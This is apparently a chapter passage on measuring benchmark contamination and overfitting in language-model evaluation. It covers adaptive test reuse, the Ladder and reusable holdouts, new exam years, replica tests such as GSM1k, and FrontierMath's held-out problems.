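All these error estimates assume that nobody used the exam to choose the model. Suppose a developer releases whichever of twenty versions scores highest on the exam, as in the earlier example, and each version would answer 90% of AIME-style questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the highest score on a 30-question paper will be about 98.5% on average. The released version will average about 90% on the next paper, a fall of more than 8 points with no change in its ability.

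The effect would usually be smaller because real versions of one model tend to miss the same questions. It also shrinks quickly as the exam gets longer. With 1,000 questions, the best of twenty versions would gain less than 2 points.

Mathematicians can limit this kind of error when the developer fixes all the candidates in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard bound for *k* models and *n* questions. If *d* is the allowed chance of failure, then with probability at least 1 − *d* every score lies within

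√(ln(2*k*/*d*)/(2*n*))

of the model's true accuracy. With 1,000 questions and *d* = 5%, this is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand. The bound is looser than the standard error because it holds for any true accuracy and covers all the models at once. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so even thousands of comparisons cost little.

Developers usually look at a score, change the model and test it again, so each new version depends on earlier scores. This is called *adaptive reuse* of a test, and in the worst case the error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*).

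Repeated scoring on the same questions can reveal information about the answer key, even if only total scores are reported. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject of a 1,000-question yes-or-no exam submits 100 answer sheets filled in by coin toss and sees only their total scores. By luck, some sheets score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then makes a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. This sheet will score about 60%, although its accuracy on new questions would still be 50%. With 1,000 random sheets, the final sheet would score about 79%.

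The square root comes from counting the models that the developer might end up with. Even if the developer learned only whether each score was above or below half, 100 scores could lead to 2¹⁰⁰ different final models. The bound has to cover them all, so 2ᵏ replaces *k* inside the logarithm. Since ln 2ᵏ is about 0.7*k*, the error grows with √*k*.

#### Limiting what the scores reveal

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reduces the number of possible histories. It assumes that a researcher cares only whether a new model beats the previous best, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls the leaderboard principle. If a new model's score improves on the best so far by more than a set step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score.

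With a step of 1 point, there can be at most about a hundred improvements between 0% and 100%, however many models the developer submits, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error in the best score after *k* submissions on *n* questions is at most of order (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). This bound again grows only slowly with the number of submissions, because *k* is inside the logarithm. But because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many questions instead of four.

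In a test that deliberately attacked the leaderboard, the ordinary kind used by the competition site Kaggle quickly became inaccurate as submissions mounted, while the Ladder's error stayed small. The Ladder's guarantee has a gap when one developer uses many accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the number of questions needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

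The *reusable holdout*, from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, allows more general feedback. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) sets out its main procedure, Thresholdout. For an exam, the organiser could split the questions at random into an open set for developers and a secret set. When a developer submits a model, the organiser compares its scores on the two. If they differ by less than a threshold, the developer receives only the open score and learns almost nothing about the secret questions. If they differ by more, the developer receives the secret score with a little random noise added, and the organiser counts this towards a fixed limit on such answers. The organiser also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer can't work out the secret score by probing for the exact cutoff.

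For a model that scores 92% on the open set and 91% on the secret set, the organiser would thus report 92%. If the model scored 80% on the secret set instead, the organiser would report roughly 80%, and this would use one unit of the budget. When the budget runs out, the organiser stops answering. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted ideas that can be detected with such a secret set grows at most with the square of the set's size.

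The worst case assumes that someone extracts as much as possible from the scores, which ordinary development may not come close to doing. Blum and Hardt reanalysed a Kaggle competition and found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Both remedies also require an organiser who controls the scoring. Anyone with a published exam and its answer key can test models on it privately as often as they like. Outsiders don't know *k* or which choices depended on earlier scores, so they can't calculate how much the final score might be inflated. They can only test the finished model on questions that its developer did not have.

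## New test years

A recurring exam supplies new questions regularly. The AIME committee writes new problems for each February's exam, so a model whose training data end in January cannot have learned from that year's published questions. A researcher scores the model on the new exam and on an older one that was already online when the developer collected the training data. If the model scored higher on the older exam partly because it had seen the questions, it should do worse on the new one.

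A model will also score lower if the new exam is harder, and difficulty can change a lot in a year. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares two years of Vietnam's school-leaving exam. In Economics and Law, a mark of 6 out of 10 was higher than the marks of 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. The number of perfect marks fell from 1,451 to 2. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much harder the new exam was, usually from the results of the people who sat each one. These results are a useful reference because the candidates saw neither exam beforehand, while the model may have seen the older one.

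### Correcting for difficulty with human results

Balunovic and colleagues made this correction with one chart for AIME and another for HMMT. Each point is a model, with its 2025 score on the horizontal axis and its 2024 score on the vertical axis. A dotted line shows how people did, pairing the 2025 and 2024 scores at each rank. For example, one point on the line pairs the score that the best tenth of entrants reached in 2025 with the score that the best tenth reached in 2024. A model above the line did better on the 2024 paper than people with the same 2025 score would have done.

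Most models lay 10 to 20 points above the line on AIME, and QwQ-32B-Preview lay nearly 60 above it. The researchers write these margins as percentages. If QwQ-32B-Preview's margin is relative to its expected score, the gap is probably nearer 20 points, since the model scored only 33.3% on AIME 2025. The gaps on HMMT were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues concluded that most leading models were contaminated with AIME 2024 questions, and that contamination was lower for HMMT because it is less prominent.

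That reading is reasonable, but luck can produce a gap of about 10 to 20 points between two 30-question exams. The same luck affected all the models, so the outlier is better evidence.

The chart also cannot separate the effect of leaked questions from the effect of tuning, such as choosing among versions of a model by their AIME 2024 scores. Balunovic and colleagues count both as contamination.

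An older score can still reflect real ability even if the model scores lower on a new test year. OpenAI released o3-mini a few days before AIME 2025, and at its highest effort setting the model scored 86.7% on the new problems.

#### A worked correction

Suppose a model scores 92% on an old exam paper and 80% on a new one, while the average human score falls from 55% to 49%. The model's drop of 12 points is 6 points larger than the human drop, and the harder paper does not explain those extra 6 points.

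This subtraction assumes, without good reason, that a point lost near 50% is equal to a point lost near 90%. One alternative is to use odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The human odds fell from 55/45 to 49/51, a drop of 21%. The model's odds on the old paper were 92/8, or 11.5. The same 21% drop would bring them to 9.0, a score of 90%. On this scale, the harder paper explains only 2 of the 12 points, leaving 10 unexplained.

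The error can also go the other way. If the committee makes only the last few problems harder, the average entrant, who rarely solved them anyway, loses almost nothing, but a strong model loses several points. Some of that loss will look like memorization.

Comparing ranks, as Balunovic and colleagues did, avoids much of this trouble because it compares the model with people at its own level. Suppose the 98th percentile of entrants scored 80% on the new paper, as the model did, and 87% on the old one. The model's expected old score is then 87%, which leaves 5 points unexplained. But few entrants score as high as the strongest models. The top 1% of entrants scored 84.4% on AIME 2025, and GPT-5 scored 95.0%. For a model at that level, the comparison depends on a handful of students or on extrapolation.

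### An earlier natural experiment

Researchers had used training cutoffs in this way before MathArena. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the engineer Horace He reported that, among the easiest problems on the programming contest site Codeforces, it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it. They also used Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.

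Problems from the two periods may differ in difficulty, so the researchers looked at differences within each period. For every problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. They then used a regression to predict the model's success from the problem's difficulty rating and GitHub count, with separate effects before and after the cutoff. If the model had learned solutions from GitHub, it should do better on problems that appeared there often, but only if they appeared before the cutoff.

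The table gives the odds ratio, with its 95% interval, for a one-unit increase in GitHub presence, measured on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.045 means the odds of success rise by 4.5%.

| Model and site | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
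| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206 to 1.749) | no problem solved |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (0.986 to 1.567) | no problem solved |

GPT-4's results on Codeforces match what a leak would produce. The evidence of a change at the cutoff is weaker for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because its two intervals overlap. All the Codeforces intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression treats each test case as a separate trial, and a single problem can have more than 500 test cases. A program that passes one case will often pass the rest, so this is the same mistake as counting four answers to one AIME problem as four problems.

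On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 73 problems from after the cutoff. With no correct answers, the results can't show whether a problem's presence on GitHub predicts success on this set. The researchers had also asked for the answer alone, without letting the models run a program. By 2025, a newer model, GPT-5, solved 55% of 20 recent Project Euler problems with programming tools.

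Two further checks gave less support. To test for memorization, Roberts and colleagues asked the models to produce each problem's title from its number. GitHub presence made no difference to the models' success. The models were worse at recalling the topic tags that Codeforces attaches to its problems when a problem had more GitHub presence. The researchers suggested that people rarely copy the tags along with the problem, and acknowledged that an unmeasured factor might affect both a problem's exposure and a model's success.

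### The 2026 editions

The strongest models now score so well on AIME and HMMT that a new year's exam hardly tests them. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 97% on both 2026 editions. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems and requires full proofs, it earned 98% of the marks. The best model released before the 2025 USAMO earned just under 5% on that exam.

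GPT-5.5 came out after all three of these competitions, so its training data may have included the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a fairer comparison with the earlier 5%, because Google released it in February 2026, a month before the olympiad. It scored 74.4%, so most of the year's improvement cannot come from training on the olympiad's problems.

A program can't check proofs against an answer key, so a jury of language models graded the USAMO solutions, and the MathArena team then reviewed all of them by hand. The review mattered for some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which as a judge gave its own solutions 85.7%, more than 11 points above the final mark.

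#### Science olympiads

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to physics, chemistry and biology. It used thirteen olympiad papers from 2023 to 2026, with official solutions and marking schemes. Former medallists checked the digitized versions, and language models marked the answers. On the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads, two of these judges came within one point of the total the medallists gave each model compared.

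Fourteen models released by May 2026 took the exams. The researchers used a stricter procedure for four 2026 contests: the Nordic-Baltic and US physics olympiads and the international physics and chemistry olympiads. GPT-5.5 had the highest average on these four, 93.3%, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 89.5%.

The two international olympiads took place in July 2026, after the release of every model tested. If earlier exams had leaked, scores should have fallen on these. In physics, all fourteen models instead scored higher on the 2026 exam than on the 2025 one, and GPT-5.5 rose from 22.1 to 29.75 out of 30. This does not rule out a leak, because Zhao and colleagues also changed how they ran the test. In 2025 every model received text only, while in 2026 the eight models that accept images received the original pages. They changed the marking procedure too. They also give human reference scores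 for 2025 but not for 2026, so their data cannot show whether the later exam was easier.

Zhao and colleagues know when each company announced its model, but not which version the service they used was running or when that version's training data ended. They identify only one narrow case in which a dated release clearly preceded the exam. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, before the July olympiads. Medallists gave it 36.7 out of 60 in chemistry and 24.1 out of 30 in physics, above the gold-medal marks of 36.6 and 23.4.

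#### National exams

Korea's university entrance exam is unusually secure because its writers live in isolation, without phones, for about 40 days beforehand. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on the exam for 2026 entry, held on 13 November 2025. Seven people typed up all 46 mathematics questions and started testing within two hours of the questions' release. Only members of the GPT-5 family got full marks, and only with some combinations of prompt language and image or text input. Grok 4, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 97 out of 100.

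Testing the models this quickly makes it very unlikely that they had trained on the published questions. The researchers also claim that no model could have learned from similar problems, but that does not follow, because decades of Korean exam papers and practice books are public. The result shows that the models could solve a new exam, but the researchers did not test them on an older one, so it is unknown how much better they would have done on it.

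The Vietnamese study compares results across years, using the marks of over a million candidates to correct for changes in difficulty. Seven of the eleven subjects became harder between 2025 and 2026. The researchers tested whether models did worse on the 2026 papers, which the ministry published on 19 June 2026, after adjusting for the change in human results. Across ten subjects, the remaining difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a null result, not as proof that the 2025 papers were absent from the training data. The comparison could have missed a moderate effect because it covered only ten subjects and the best models scored close to full marks.

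Results on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges are similar, without any correction. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared models' scores on exam papers from 2019 to 2024 with their scores on the May 2025 paper. It reports falls of 5.3 points for GPT-5, 4.7 for o3 and 4.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while open models stayed level or rose by up to 1.9. With 190 items, sampling error is more than 4 points either way even for a model scoring 90%, so these falls could be due to chance.

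### Whether the questions were really new

Everything described so far depends on the training cutoff, which outsiders have to rely on the developer to report. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a small amount of text from after its stated cutoff. Developers can also add newer material during fine-tuning, long after collecting the main training data.

Cutoffs are also moving closer to the exams. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles that people posted online, sets aside those posted from May 2026 onwards as a check. Six of the nine models tested had a stated cutoff in April 2026 or earlier, but the other three had one in June, so they may have seen some of the newest puzzles in training. The evaluation set included only 56 puzzles from May onwards, and the researchers note that a lower score on them could equally mean that recent puzzles are harder.

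When a test is released only once, it is often impossible to compare models trained before its release with models trained after it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried to group twelve models by whether their training cutoff came before or after the release of each of eleven benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model's cutoff came after the release, which left no earlier model for comparison. Annual exams avoid this problem because a new test is added each year.

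When a model's cutoff is only a few weeks before an exam, the length of its replies can give a further hint about whether it had seen the questions. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) used AIME 2026 instead of the previous year's exam to reduce the risk of leaked questions, although the exam took place in February and one developer's cutoff was in January. In an earlier trial on AIME 2025, a Claude Sonnet model at low effort had answered two problems correctly with about ten tokens each, too few for any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam. Answering a hard problem correctly without any working suggests recall, but this comparison covers only two pairs of problems, and problems in the same position are only roughly equal in difficulty from year to year.

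#### Old problems in a new paper

A question on a new exam may have already appeared elsewhere. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool to search the web for earlier versions of the 2025 AIME and HMMT problems. They found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and of 1 HMMT problem, mostly on question-and-answer sites.

The first AIME problem, for example, asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b* these are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. With *b* above 9, *b* + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. A model that had learned from the Quora page would have most of the solution.

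Eight problems are worth up to 27 points, but the researchers judged that most of them were easy and that they did not affect the overall results. A strong model would have solved most of them anyway. Where the earlier versions did help, they raised the score on the new paper and narrowed the gap between the years, which makes contamination of the older paper harder to detect. A test can therefore be contaminated even if it is dated after the cutoff. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) make this point in *Uncheatable Eval*, drawing on earlier research on contamination.

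### Whether people are a fair yardstick

A correction based on human results assumes that equally able people took both years' exams. That assumption is doubtful for any exam that people choose to take or have to qualify for. Students qualify for the AIME through an earlier contest, so a change in that contest or its pass mark changes who takes the AIME.

*Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) describes a national school-leaving exam in which the authorities moved the English essay from national to local marking. Fewer pupils from academic schools then chose English, probably because they expected the local version to be harder. The remaining entrants would have had a lower average even on an identical test, and anyone judging difficulty by that average would have concluded that the exam had become harder.

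Testing specialists often handle this with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both editions. If this year's entrants do worse on the shared questions, they are weaker than last year's, but if they do worse only on the other questions, the paper is harder. The school-leaving exam has no anchor items, and they wouldn't suit a test of models on new questions, because a shared question is no longer new in its second year.

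Even with identical entrants, the correction works only if exams that are harder for people are also harder for models. The Vietnamese data give reason to doubt this. Nguyen and colleagues ranked eighteen exams by the average human mark and by each model's mark. The rank correlation between the human ranking and each of the eight models' rankings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) ranged from −0.14 to 0.35, and none was significant. The models' rankings were much closer to one another, with a correlation of 0.86 between Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5. The 2025 mathematics exam had the lowest average human mark, 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it.

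This does not rule out the method. The eighteen exams cover different subjects, and mathematics is, unsurprisingly, easy for models but not for people. A correction between two AIME papers assumes only that, within one subject and style, years that are harder for people are also harder for models. Nobody has tested that assumption on enough years to be confident of it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) gives an indirect reason for caution. It asked more than 20 models how hard questions would be for students, and their estimates tended to match one another instead of the students' results.

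Comparing models with each other would remove the need for a human baseline, but it requires at least one model that could not have seen the older exam paper, and few current models meet that condition.

#### Unfinished answers

New problems can also lower a model's score by making it run on without reaching an answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examined a model with a cutoff of July 2024. The model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. It settled on an answer for 62.0% of the older problems but only 36.7% of the new ones, and every answer it settled on for AIME 2025 was right. The drop in score alone would look like a strong sign of memorization.

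*Token Budget Saturation* concludes that the new problems were harder or less familiar, and that the model had not relied on memorized answers. The first conclusion may be right, but the second does not follow, because a model that half remembers a solution will also reach an answer sooner. A leak of the older problems could therefore have raised the share of them that the model finished.

The same study found a small trace of memorization in the older problems. When the model failed to settle, its answer was right 6.6% of the time on the older problems and never on the 2025 paper. But it failed to settle in only 19 of the 2025 problems, and at a 6.6% success rate it would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time by chance.

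### Full marks and familiar papers

If a model would score near 100% without a leak, a leak can't create much of a gap between old and new test years. For a model that would score 97% on an old paper, remembering every answer adds at most 3 points, less than the value of a single AIME question. The best models already score near 100% on AIME and HMMT. In Vietnam, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged more than 9.6 out of 10 and got full marks on eight of the eighteen exams.

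A near-perfect score on a new exam can make it less important whether the model had memorized answers to earlier ones. If a model scored 97% on AIME 2026 without having seen it, the model did not need leaked answers to do well on AIME problems, whatever it remembered from earlier years.

To leave room for scores to rise, the MathArena team built Apex from twelve 2025 competition problems that no model they tried in August 2025 could solve. By 2026 the best score on it was 80%. Apex is harder than a regular competition, but models trained in 2026 may have already seen its problems and their solutions.

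A new edition of an exam also follows the pattern of earlier ones, as Aristo's Regents exams did, so a high score on it cannot rule out shallow generalization. In the Korean mathematics exam, the question at each number has kept the same format and point value from year to year since 2022. *LearnOpt* (2026) classified the questions in NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools, by the kind of thinking they required. The mix of these kinds held steady from 2016 to 2021 even as the topics varied, although the board had never published that mix.

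On the Vietnamese exam, a candidate with no knowledge of the subject can earn marks by following a pattern in the answers. One part has four questions, each with four statements to mark true or false, and carries 40% of the marks. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the string of four answers that would earn the most if used for every question. They chose the string using nineteen exams, tested it on a twentieth, and repeated this until each of the twenty had been left out once. The chosen string was always "true, true, false, false". It earned between 11% and 24% of all the marks on the left-out exam, and on eighteen of the twenty it earned more than tossing a coin for each statement, which earns about 12%. In mathematics, the first statement was true in all 96 questions that the ministry set over the two years, so a candidate who had noticed this in the 2025 papers could have used it in 2026.

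## Newly written copies and secret test sets

Researchers have to wait for examiners to hold a new year's exam, and it may be harder than the last one. Researchers who want a closer match can write a *replica test*, a new set of questions made to resemble an existing test in style and difficulty. A lower score on the replica can still come from harder questions rather than from leaks or tuning, so researchers spend most of their effort ruling that out.

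### Rebuilding two image tests

The best-known replica tests come from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which are used to measure how well programs sort pictures into categories. Researchers had been improving programs against the same test pictures for almost ten years, and many suspected that the scores no longer reflected real ability.

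The team collected new pictures from the original sources and followed the original instructions. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 photographs from the website Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the old ones and checked by paid online workers. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 pictures, labelled by two graduate students on the team instead of the students who had labelled the first set.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet program went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split such a fall into three parts. Written in terms of accuracy, with "pool" for all the pictures that the same procedure could have produced, the split is

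old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on old pool) + (accuracy on old pool − accuracy on new pool) + (accuracy on new pool − new score)

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, or how much tuning to the old test set has raised the score on it. The middle one is the *distribution gap*, any difference in difficulty between the two pools. The last is sampling error, which with 10,000 pictures is about 1 point either way, far too little to explain the fall.

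Recht and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of tuning and difficulty using one program's scores, so they compared many programs from a decade of work. The later programs had been through more rounds of tuning, and if that had produced their high scores, they should have done little better than the earlier ones on the new pictures. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely cause of the lower scores.

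The slopes are weaker evidence than the ranking, because a program that starts at 98.4% has few points to lose. The odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 2.9 for the best CIFAR-10 program and 2.2 for a much weaker one, which went from 85.6% to 73.1%. So whether the later programs coped better depends on the scale. Neither scale gives any sign that their lead came from tuning.

The researchers also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures. They had closely followed the published procedure for an unusually well-documented test, but small choices in how people filtered the pictures still made their version about 11 points harder. Anyone who writes a replica of an exam can make the same mistake.

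### Public and hidden scores on Kaggle

Random splitting avoids this problem. On Kaggle, contest organisers divide the test items at random into a public and a private part. Competitors submit answers to all the items but see only their public scores until the contest ends. The two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a public score higher than the private one suggests tuning to the public part.

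Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. The five competitions with larger gaps all had either a very small test set or a split that was not properly random. Public scores predicted private scores well even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions.

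The best submissions are the most likely to have been tuned, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth by public score. In the four most popular accuracy contests, this group's public and private scores differed by about 1 point at most. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were still more common than expected, which suggests some mild overfitting. As a rough guide, they recommend at least 10,000 test items to protect against it, far more than GSM8K or a year of AIME contains.

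These results are reassuring about the adaptive reuse described earlier, where developers see scores and adjust their models. They are much weaker evidence about published exams, because Kaggle competitors had the test items without the answers, and their programs did not train on web text that might contain the answer key.

### GSM1k, a copy of a school arithmetic test

In 2024 the company Scale AI applied the replica design to language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 problems to match GSM8K and called the set GSM1k. In one of them, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 from the trade, and the model has to find the selling price. (It is $44.)

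People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. The writers produced 2,108 drafts. Reviewers checked them, and other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Scale AI discarded every draft on which the two answers differed, about a third of the total. Another review left 1,375, and the researchers dropped 170 more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with big numbers.

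#### Checking the difficulty

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether people could tell the two sets apart. They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four old and one new, and paid them for finding the new one. The participants found it in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

To compare the difficulty of the two sets, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set looked slightly easier, if anything. But with only 14 people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about half a problem fewer on GSM1k to one more, treating the two averages as independent. The test also measured speed, so it could miss a difference of a few points in accuracy between sets that take equally long.

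As a further check, the researchers tested two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K. Each model did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak support because models of that generation could solve too few such problems for a difference to show clearly.

#### Which models fell

The largest drops were about 8 points. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both sets, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k. GSM1k may be slightly easier than the original set, because discarding every draft that two people answered differently probably removed some hard problems along with the faulty ones.

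For a model scoring near 80%, the sampling error on the difference between sets of these sizes is about 3 points either way. Sampling error therefore doesn't explain an 8-point fall, but it could explain a fall of 2 or 3 points in a single model. Comparing models gives stronger evidence than any single fall, because some models scored lower while others with similar GSM8K scores did not. A harder replica could explain this difference only if the added difficulty affected some models more than others.

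A drop in score did not mean that a model had only memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The models' developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that a leak no longer mattered. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for its largest model only.

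#### Leaks and other causes

Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models tend to give higher probability to text they have seen. Models with higher likelihoods tended to have larger gaps. They report 0.36 as the rank correlation between likelihood and gap in one place, and as the square of that correlation in others. The figure is probably the correlation itself, because that fits better with the 0.29 they report for another measure, Kendall's τ. If so, differences in likelihood account for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by gap.

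Several models did not fit the pattern:

- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and the researchers suspect that this grader passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.
- The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high likelihood but had almost no gap. Their training data are public, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems there.
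- One version of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood of all and another had the highest, yet their gaps were similar.

A few leaked problems therefore don't necessarily raise a score. Scores can also be too high without any leak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems that resembled GSM8K or picked the model version that scored best on it.

Two later papers accept that scores fell but are cautious about the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing models, concludes that GSM1k does not isolate contamination from other explanations. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists three explanations that scores alone cannot distinguish: memorization, a replica that is harder in some way nobody matched, and tuning to GSM8K's conventions. It proposes comparing a model's internal activity on the two sets, after first doing an easy check on the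 replica. The check tests whether a simple classifier can tell the sets apart using features unrelated to memorization. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets are well matched, at least on those features.

#### GSM1k after 2024

Scale AI initially kept GSM1k private but promised to publish the problems once three unrelated open models reached 95% on them, or in June 2025 at the latest. It has since put them online as the *gsm1k* dataset. The company had also built a public ranking on the set, which Scale Labs' *Math* page marks as deprecated since January 2025.

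GSM1k can therefore no longer serve as a held-out test for new models, which may have trained on it. Researchers would also learn little from it about the best models, since even the small Qwen3-8B scores about 93% on GSM8K. GSM1k's 2024 results remain useful as a record of how much two similar models' scores could differ on unseen questions.

### FrontierMath and its owner

Publishing an answer key can make a score meaningless. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 model trained on public test questions scored 98.2% on GSM8K, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 95.6%. Some organisations therefore keep their questions permanently secret and run the models themselves.

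FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. Most of the problems are not public, but one of the companies whose models are tested on them has access to them.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its funder. It later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problem text. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

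The holdout was still unfinished at that point. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised Epoch's messages about it as muddled, because one staff member had implied that it existed while another had said the team was still working on it.

#### Scores on the held-out problems

Epoch AI has since published several results for the two parts separately. By the time Epoch AI wrote *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, but neither the text nor the solutions of the other 20. The table also includes Tier 4 results for GPT-5 Pro, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and for GPT-5.2 Pro, from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

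| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (at least one of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the held-out problems. They should have done worse if OpenAI's access had inflated these scores. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and it described neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps as statistically significant.

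That reading is fair, but the test is weak. In Tiers 1 to 3, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap runs from about 5 points in the model's favour to 25 points against it. With only 53 held-out problems, Epoch could reliably detect only inflation of about 21 points or more.

Tier 4 results are hard to interpret for a different reason. A gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two parts were equally hard. The held-out problems may be easier for models, which could hide some inflation on the rest. Testing models from other companies could help settle this, because their developers have neither part. If those models also do better on the held-out problems, those problems are probably easier.

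Secrecy also can't guarantee that a problem is new in every respect. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the mathematics the problem's author meant to test. The author didn't know about the preprint. Nobody had leaked the problem, and Epoch AI allows models to look up papers.

#### Errors in 42% of the problems

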